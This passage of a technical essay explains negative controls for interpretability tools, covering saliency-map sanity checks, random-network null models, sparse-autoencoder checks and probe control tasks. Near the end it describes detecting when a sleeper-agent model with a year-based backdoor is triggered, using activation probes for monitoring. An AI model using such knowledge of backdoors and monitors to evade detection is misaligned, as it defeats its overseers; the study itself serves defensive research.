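Statisticians distinguish two ways of testing for bias. A **falsification test** assumes the bias is small and looks for evidence against that, while an **equivalence test** assumes the bias is large and requires evidence that it isn't. Suppose researchers had decided to tolerate a spurious odds ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. The summer result passes the falsification test because its interval includes 1, but it would fail the equivalence test because the interval extends well beyond both limits.

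Equivalence testing doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) shows that even when a study's results can be compared with a trial, any situation in which the bias stays within the tolerance has an almost indistinguishable counterpart in which the bias spikes far outside it. Data alone can't rule out such spikes, so researchers have to assume that the bias varies smoothly or is limited in some other way.

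Even a precise null result may mislead, because the control can be less biased than the main comparison. Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that the relative size of the two biases matters more than the power to detect a small association in the control. For similar reasons, researchers can't just subtract the control's estimate from the main one. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* shows that errors in measuring either exposure would distort the result. Some researchers instead use dozens of controls to estimate how large the bias tends to be.

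A negative control must be subject to the same bias as the main analysis. This condition is the hardest to check, and researchers discuss it least. According to Bots and colleagues, a review of 184 papers with negative controls found that 43.5% didn't name the bias they were looking for, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

### Applying the logic to interpretability tools

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, adapts this logic to machine learning. An algorithm meant to predict which students will succeed shouldn't predict their race or gender equally well, so the test compares its errors in predicting success with its errors in predicting race or gender. In an admissions example, the algorithm predicted success significantly better than it predicted gender, but not significantly better than it predicted race. Coston's test checks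 the predictive model, but the same logic can check an interpretability tool if the negative control is applied to the tool, as epidemiologists apply it to a study.

When a tool reports that the arthritis model relies on the hospital tag, it makes a causal claim, like a study reporting that a vaccine prevents deaths. The other parts correspond as follows:

| | Flu study | Interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
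| **Exposure** | Vaccination | The tag in the X-ray |
| **Outcome** | Death during the flu season | The model's score for arthritis |
| **Confounder** | Frailty | Anything that occurs together with the tag and changes the score, such as more severe disease at the tagged hospital |
| **Measurement bias** | Differences in how often doctors look for an illness | A tendency to highlight sharp-edged text |
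| **Negative control outcome** | Death before the flu season | The score that a clean model gives the same X-rays |
| **Negative control exposure** | A routine eye test | A similar mark that the arthritis model ignores |

Researchers have used both kinds of control without using these names. The clean models in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues are negative control outcomes, because the images stay the same but the score no longer depends on the tag. The unused fields in Pando are negative control exposures, because the tool scores a field that has no effect on the same model's answer.

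The test that a good control must pass follows from separating the tool's report into two parts. For a feature c and a model f, write

report(c, f) = reliance(c, f) + bias(c, f)

where the bias is whatever the tool would report without any reliance. (Real tools needn't add the two so neatly, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) In a control with feature c′ and model f′, the reliance is zero, so the report consists entirely of bias. That tells the engineer about her own case only if bias(c′, f′) resembles bias(c, f). At the least, the tool's bias must show up in the control whenever it affects the main test. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* sets essentially this condition for genetic studies.

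Both parts of the condition can be tested:

1. **The feature has no effect.** The spurious score checks this for a clean model.
2. **A bad tool fails.** Researchers run the control with a tool that they know has the bias in question, such as an edge detector. It will highlight the tag on a tagged X-ray even for a clean model, so the control exposes it. It would pass on an untagged X-ray, which is why the clean model needs tagged images.

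Researchers have to repeat the second check for each suspected bias. An edge detector shows that a control is sensitive to sharp edges, but not that it is sensitive to correlations between features. To check for sensitivity to correlations, they could use a tool that measures only how often the tag and a high score occur together.

The problem with wheat and oranges applies here as well. Suppose the arthritis model uses the tag and ignores a sticker that nearly always appears beside it. A tool that reports the sticker is wrong about the sticker but may still be right about the tag. To avoid confusing the sticker with the tag, researchers should place the sticker independently of the tag, or compare only images in which the tag is the same.

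The control also has to go through every step that leads to the engineer's conclusion, including any choice between results. *Phantom Evidence* shows that if a single analysis gives a convincing false result with probability γ, picking the best of m independent analyses raises the probability to 1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ. With γ = 2% and 20 settings of a heatmap tool, that is about 33%. An engineer who tries 20 settings on her own model but only one on the clean model would greatly underestimate her false-alarm rate.

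### What can be changed in a network

The main difference from epidemiology is that researchers can retrain or alter a network, whereas epidemiologists cannot make frail people robust and repeat the same winter. A network's owner can train a clean version for comparison, and can also randomise the network's weights, an approach that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability claims should be specific enough to test by modifying or retraining the model.

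An epidemiologist has to argue from background knowledge that a control lacks the causal effect, but an engineer can test this by running the network again. The engineer can also study the shared bias by experiment, for instance by fading or moving the tag and checking how the tool's report on the clean model changes.

Retraining can still change more than the researcher intended. A clean model that never saw a tag may represent tagged images differently from one that saw tags and learned to ignore them, and that difference may affect a tool's output. To share more of the bias, the clean model should be trained on the same number of tagged images in every class. Similarly, the control for a narrowly fine-tuned language model should have the same amount of fine-tuning, but on harmless data.

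An engineer who receives only a finished model may be unable to retrain it, but she can still use a negative control exposure. She pastes her own mark into the X-rays, with lettering of the same size and contrast as any text already there. If the tool highlights the mark even though the model's output doesn't change, she has reason to distrust the tool when it highlights other text.

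## Random networks and random features as negative controls

Randomising the weights of a trained network erases everything it learned. This takes seconds, whereas training a clean model takes time and data and requires the engineer to know which feature to leave out. If a tool gives the same explanation before and after randomisation, the explanation can't depend on what the network learned. Researchers use the randomised network as a null model, meaning a network altered to lack the computation under study, to see what a tool reports by default.

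### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this kind for attribution methods.

- **Random weights:** they made a heatmap for a trained network, randomised its weights and made another heatmap for the same image. They randomised single layers, the whole network, and more and more layers from the output downwards.
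- **Random labels:** they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed, however many layers they randomised. On the network trained on random labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive credit to most of a handwritten digit.

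The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. For a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible in the attributions after several groups of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated gradients multiplies by the image's own pixel values, so the bird's outline can appear even when the gradients are noise.

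Guided backpropagation's heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, and Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to explain how edges can appear without any learning. The network slides one random 3 × 3 filter w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 for a unit that is active and 0 for one that isn't. In a uniform patch of the image, every pixel has the same pattern of active neighbours and so the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out in the heatmap.

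### How the task and the measure affect the result

A heatmap that doesn't change when the network's weights are randomized may still be correct. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network's output may also depend on the digit. They see this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

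They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, and only one of them determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network. They conclude that the method may have failed the 2018 tests because of the tasks used. However, they judged these heatmaps by eye, a habit the 2018 tests were meant to replace.

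Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. One factor in the structural similarity index, which the planted-tag studies also used, is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between two heatmaps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in a test that rewards change. A method that drew random static would pass. In deep networks, gradients statistically resemble noise, which may be why the plain gradient did so well.

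Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The test has its own weakness, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data.

Their other objection is that randomising a network from the top leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the random layers above them can't either, so a correct heatmap leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. After the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones.

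Strong activations also tend to stay influential regardless of the weights above them. Suppose every activation in one group is at least K times as large as every activation in another group of the same size. With random weights, the probability that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most the probability that a standard Cauchy variable exceeds K, which is about 3% for K = 10. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

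Researchers still use the test. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list sanity-check failures among the common problems of attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its heatmaps show what the model sees. This is weak evidence, because heatmaps of pure noise would also have low similarity.

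### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after this study and uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain nothing relevant.

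The salmon's result came from running many tests without correcting for their number, and it disappears after such a correction. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If none of 10,000 voxels responds to the photographs, a 5% threshold will still flag about 500 of them. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5%.

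Corrections also hide real effects. In an example from *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a corrected brain image shows activity only on the right side, but the weaker results below the threshold are much more symmetrical.

*Dead Salmons* reproduces the error with a randomly weighted BERT. It averages the activations for each of 300 sentences from film reviews, splits them into their main directions of variation and correlates each direction with the review's sentiment. Some correlations pass the 5% threshold but, according to the paper, should disappear after correction for the number of tests. Strong effects that a random network also produces are a harder problem, because they aren't due to chance and no such correction will remove them.

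### A p-value from random networks

*Dead Salmons* handles these cases by replacing the usual comparison with guessing by a comparison with null models:

1. Choose a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Run the tool on the real network to get T_real.
3. Make B null models, run the whole analysis on each and record its T.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null models with T ≥ T_real) / (B + 1).

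If 3 of 100 null models do at least as well as the real network, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The formula adds one to each count because the real network is ranked along with the B null models. If it were just another random network, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places, so it would get p ≤ 0.05 at most 5% of the time, whatever B is. B does set the smallest possible p, which is 1/21 for 20 null models and 1/101 for 100.

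That limit matters when someone tests many layers. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. An analyst would need at least 239 null models to reach that threshold.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each:

| What the probe predicts | Network | What the researchers randomised | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with the null models |
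|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment of a film review** | BERT | The whole network | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| **Part of speech of each word** | BERT | The whole network | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| **Latitude and longitude of a named place** | Pythia-160m | Everything except the word embeddings | The embeddings alone do much better | The final layers are significantly better |

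BERT's later layers came closer to beating the random networks on sentiment. A random network still gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "terrible" and which with "wonderful". The result doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment, only that its training added too little to this for the test to detect, at least with averaged activations and 1,000 sentences.

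In the third task, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The improvement was statistically significant because the random networks differed so little from one another. The low p-value shows that training changed the result, but the size of the change indicates whether the model has learned much about geography.

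Null models also can't show which of several good explanations is right, which the paper treats as the deeper problem. Its example is a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A tool that looks for the smallest part that can reproduce the outputs could return A alone or B alone. Comparison with random networks wouldn't distinguish these answers, because both fit perfectly. A researcher can test the explanation that contains only B by setting A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but that explanation predicts 0.

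### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder should find what a network has learned, so one trained on a random network might be expected to find nothing that makes sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

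- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with all its weights randomised, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before training
- a control in which each word got new random numbers every time it appeared

To score a feature, one language model describes it from the texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activate the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones.

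The control narrows down the explanation because it changed only whether a word had the same numbers each time it appeared. A random layer keeps much of that consistency. If an activation combines a few features from a large set, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

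A feature that responds to "Tuesday" in a random network is real, and that description of it is accurate, but it is not evidence that the network learned anything about Tuesdays.

A different measure did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. For each feature, the researchers calculated the entropy of its activation over words, H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on word t. Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to a single word and high for one that responds to many. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as it would if the features were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in the randomised models. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, though, because the meaningless control had high entropy throughout.

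### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and put the randomness in the tool. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the network's activations. The researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of restriction:

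- **Frozen decoder:** every direction stays at its random starting value.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The researchers scored each autoencoder on four standard measures. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder preserves. Interpretability is how well a language model can predict, from a description of a feature, which texts activate it. Probing is how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as a text's language, where guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, they transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

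| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline in the headline results | Results with a fully frozen part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruction** | 0.85 | 0.79 | Decoder 0.58, encoder 0.60 |
| **Interpretability** | 0.90 | 0.87 | Encoder: about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| **Probing** | 0.72 | 0.69 | Decoder 0.70, encoder 0.65 |
| **Editing** | 0.72 | 0.73 | Decoder 0.57 to 0.62, encoder 0.63 |

(The last column comes from particular settings. For example, the fully trained autoencoder in its probing comparison scored 0.70.)

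The headline figures seem to come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any direction at right angles to it)

so training can determine up to 36% of its squared length. Its cosine similarity to a useful direction can reach about 0.6. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even the closest of the autoencoder's 73,728 random starting directions would only reach about 0.1.

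Which part is frozen also matters, because the interpretability and probing scores depend on when features are active, and the encoder determines that. A random decoder is therefore a poor negative control for these scores. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it scored worse on both. So the metrics can detect random activation patterns, but they are barely sensitive to decoder directions that have stayed close to random.

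### Whether the autoencoders or the metrics are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. Heap and colleagues take a similar position. An early version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the current title criticizes the metrics.

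The metrics have other problems too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests in a standard benchmark, SAEBench, five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores have to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. This gives a rough standard for judging the headline gaps:

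| Measure | Fully trained minus random baseline | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| **Probing with one feature** | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| **Editing** | −0.01 | 0.004 |

By this standard, the trained autoencoder is slightly better on interpretability, the probing gap could be noise, and the baseline is slightly better at editing. The thresholds come from repeated scoring of a single autoencoder, so they don't account for differences between training runs, which could be larger. Editing scores also depend on how strong the edits are. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results of comparisons can depend on whether researchers equalise the size of the edits or their effect on the output.

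Another SAEBench test is meant to measure how well an autoencoder helps remove a shortcut. Researchers train a probe on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. They then switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin found that with 500 features switched off, autoencoders scored worse as they trained. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones at the test's standard setting. The score is therefore a poor guide for an engineer choosing an autoencoder to remove her model's reliance on a hospital tag.

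Probing did better. On the artificial data, its scores generally rose with the autoencoder's true quality when the features were ones the autoencoder was expected to learn. For features outside that set, which served as negative controls, the correlation was weak or negative. The most reliable version of probing uses 113 datasets instead of five, but it was still poor at separating variants of the same design.

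These findings make high benchmark scores weaker evidence for autoencoders, but they don't show that autoencoders fail. Korznikov and colleagues tested for failure more directly by planting 3,200 features in artificial activations with 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs preserved about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

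When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others found three out of 3,200. The fourth design's result shows that the features could be found. Since the features were known to be present and most designs missed them, the autoencoders were partly responsible for the failures. A hospital tag that appears in few training images would be a rare feature, and all four designs tended to miss rare features.

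### Choosing a null model

A good negative control shares the real test's sources of error. For an engineer who wants to know whether her model relies on a hospital tag, the main options compare as follows:

| Null model | What it keeps from the real model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully random weights** | The architecture and the images | Misses any error that depends on what a network has learned |
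| **Partly random weights** | Also some of the trained layers | May keep part of the computation under study |
| **Training on shuffled labels** | The architecture, images and training procedure | Learns by memorising, so it may represent images differently |
| **Clean model** | Nearly everything except reliance on the tag | Requires retraining and a suspected feature |

Full randomisation catches tools that trace edges. But a tool that reports the tag for every trained network could still pass the 2018 test by giving a different result for a random network, even though its false-alarm rate on clean models would be 100%.

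The 2022 study of planted hospital tags allows a rough check, because it included clean models, which ignore the tag. A useful method's heatmap should be closer to the ideal one for a model that relies on the tag than for a clean model. Averaged over the hand, knee and dog images, the difference in similarity was 0.13 for guided backpropagation, 0.10 for integrated gradients, 0.06 for SmoothGrad and 0.04 for the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation, which failed the 2018 test on random networks, separated the two kinds of model best, and the plain gradient, which passed, separated them worst. The differences are small, and noise in the plain gradient's heatmaps probably reduces its figure. Even so, passing the test on random networks is a poor reason to choose a method.

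A random network can also respond to the tag, even without training, because the tag changes the input and so may change the output. A heatmap that highlights the tag could then be correct. The engineer can check by adding the tag to some X-rays and measuring how much the random network's output changes.

**Partial randomisation** makes this problem worse. If the lower layers have learned to detect lettering, random layers above them will respond to lettering too. Partial randomisation is better suited to finding where a model computes something. In the geography experiment, keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest isolated what the later layers had added.

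**Shuffled labels** give a network that has gone through real training, so its activations are more realistic than those of a random network. But the network has to memorise individual images, and a tag that appears on some of them may help it do so. For probes, researchers often shuffle only the labels that the probe learns from. This shows how well a probe can do by chance, but it doesn't reveal how much information a random network would have passed on. (Control tasks, which give words arbitrary labels, are a related check.)

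The clean model's errors are the most similar to the real model's, because it has learned the same task from similar images. Yona and Greenfeld used a version of this control when they trained two networks on the same images to identify different objects.

If nobody suspects a shortcut, the engineer doesn't know what to leave out when she builds a clean model. A tool's developers can still measure its false-alarm rate on their own clean models, but she may have only randomised copies of her network to compare it with. *Dead Salmons* points out that these copies take little compute even for large models, since many null models need no retraining.

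## Whether a probe finds what a model uses or only what it encodes

Suppose a probe can tell from an arthritis model's activations whether an X-ray had a hospital tag, and it is right 95% of the time. There are three possible reasons:

- The model **uses** the tag, so its activations have to record it.
- The model only **carries** the information. The tag changed the input and the change reached the activations, but the output doesn't depend on it.
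- The **probe learned the task** itself. A flexible classifier with enough training data can work out the answer from activations that are little more than a copy of the input.

A model can encode a shortcut without relying on it, and this is common. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials where a language model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one set of these trials, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time.

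### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. In the real task, a probe receives ELMo's activations for a word and picks one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun". The control task works as follows:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that common tags stay common.
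2. Use that tag wherever the word occurs. "Run" might be an adverb in both "a long run" and "they run".
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Compare the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. In an invented example, a small probe tags 900 of 1,000 test words correctly in the real task and 600 in the control task, so its selectivity is 30 percentage points. A larger probe gets 910 and 880, for a selectivity of 3 points. The larger probe is more accurate, but it may have achieved this by memorising words, since most English words are usually used as only one part of speech.

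Hewitt and Liang found nearly the same pattern:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| **One hidden layer, 1,000 units** | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| **Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each** | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| **One hidden layer, 10 units** | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, didn't help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

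Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

A selective probe probably hasn't just memorised the task. It may still be reading information that the model never uses.

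### What control accuracy depends on

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that the control task and another common check disagree about their method. They put 200 learned artificial tokens before the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag, instead of attaching a classifier to it. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, and also ran all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

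| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| **Multilayer probe** | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| **Linear probe** | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the random network, it barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least.

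Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. All three methods did worse on the random tags when GPT-2's weights were random, and prompting's accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%.

But the random network isn't a fair test of prompting either. The artificial tokens act through the network, and Li and colleagues suggest that noise in a random network may stop the tokens from learning the task. With a trained network, the same method learned three-quarters of the random tags, so it can memorise. A researcher who reported only one of these checks could rank the three methods in either order, depending on which one they chose.

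### Controlling for position in a chain of reasoning

Random tags control for word identity because a part-of-speech probe could exploit it. Other probes have other confounders, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the control labels to one of them in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

In one experiment, researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step, and saved the activation state at each token. They then copied each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, and a linear probe had to predict the label from the state. Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the chain.

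Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe:

- The **origin control** gives all states at the same position one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions.
- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer match the individual states.

The table gives the average AUC over 25 tasks:

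| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, layer 29** | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| **Qwen, layer 25** | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that a probe can partly recognise positions. The within-position control shows that this helps little, because predicting each position's success rate gives an AUC only slightly above 0.5.

Question difficulty may be another confounder. Some questions may be easier, with more of their states recovering the answer at every position. The within-position control removes this pattern by shuffling labels across questions, but the real labels keep it, so the real probe may partly be detecting easy questions. Shuffling labels among the states of each question would test for this.

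An engineer could adapt the method to X-rays. If she worried that a probe for the hospital tag was detecting the scanner instead, she could shuffle the tag labels among images from the same scanner, train a new probe on the shuffled labels, and see how well it did.

### A property that the model has no reason to use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the model's training data, whereas control tasks change the probe's labels. Changing the training data is a more direct negative control for claims about what a model uses.

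Like the classifiers tested with *UNMASK*, their models judged whether one sentence implied another. To make tense useless for this task, the researchers kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. They trained one model on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of all the pairs. Then they probed both models for tense on separate sentences in which it varied. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

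These were the probe accuracies for one type of network, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Varied during the model's training | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| **Tense** | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| **Number of the subject** | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| **Number of the object** | 76.11% | 75.48% |

Across four types of network and three properties, holding the property constant during training lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Probes scored above 72% on all 12 models trained this way. Anyone who treated accuracy well above chance as a sign that a model relies on the property would have concluded that all 12 did.

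Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings. When one type of network started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy depended little on whether tense had varied during training.

The researchers also ran an artificial version of the task, in which a pair of strings counts as a match if both begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". In one condition, they inserted the letter "c" into some strings at random, so it was useless for the task. In another, they put it in both strings of every matching pair, which made it a planted shortcut. Probes detected the "c" well above chance in both conditions. Smaller networks carried less information about it, although they did the main task about as well.

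This is close to the two-by-two design, but the published comparison doesn't check whether the models rely on tense. Holding tense constant doesn't train a model either to use it or to ignore it, so a model trained only on the past tense might respond arbitrarily to the present tense. It is also unclear whether the models trained on varied sentences used tense. Changing the tense of some sentences and rerunning the models would show whether tense affects their outputs, much as the spurious score does for a planted tag.

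A property's usefulness can still affect how strongly a network represents it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), which also controlled how relevant each feature was, found that training strengthened the relevant features and only partly suppressed the irrelevant ones. A probe for a feature might therefore do somewhat better on a model that uses it.

### Probing models that rely on a shortcut less

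There are few published detection and false-alarm rates for probes tested on planted shortcuts and clean models. The closest comparison uses a natural shortcut, and its result is the opposite of what we would expect if the probe detected what the model relies on.

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studies models that predict whether one sentence implies another. These models tend to predict that it does when the second sentence reuses the words of the first, even for a pair such as "The judge paid the lawyer" and "The lawyer paid the judge". Debiasing methods are meant to prevent this. In most of them, a weak model learns the shortcut, and the main model then trains with less weight on the examples where the shortcut gives the right answer.

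On test pairs where word overlap was misleading, an ordinary BERT model was right 38.9% of the time and the best debiased one 75.3%. A probe for word overlap was right 88.8% of the time on the ordinary model and 93.6% on the debiased one. The shortcut was easier to detect in the model that relied on it less. The same was true of all eight debiased models in this experiment.

Mendelson and Belinkov also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the probe's labels using the activations. Fewer bits mean the information is easier to extract. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, information about the shortcut tended to be easier to extract from models that relied on it less, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The seventh correlation was −0.26. Each correlation is uncertain because it comes from only six to eight models.

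A debiased model may need to recognise word overlap to correct for it, which would explain the result. But none of these models was confirmed to be clean, and a model trained from the start on data without the shortcut might behave differently.

Probes have done very well at the related task of detecting when a backdoor has been triggered. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model with a backdoor triggered by, for example, the year 2024. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations for prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "no" from its average activations for the same prompts answered "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, though none of the prompts used to find it contained the trigger.

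This detects when a model known to have a backdoor is about to use it, which is useful for monitoring. It doesn't measure how often a probe would find a backdoor in a model not known to have one. The triggered prompts also differ from the others in their text, so the right negative control is a clean model given the same prompts. If the direction also separated the two sets of prompts in the clean model, it would be responding at least partly to the trigger's wording.

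### Erasing a property

To test whether a model uses information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT's ability to predict words:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses. For a probe with one direction w, the activation h becomes h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.
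3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too. Repeat until a probe does about as well as always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing any part of the activations can do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

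| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammatical relation** | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| **Detailed part of speech** | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| **Broad part of speech** | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| **Type of named entity** | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| **Start of a phrase** | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
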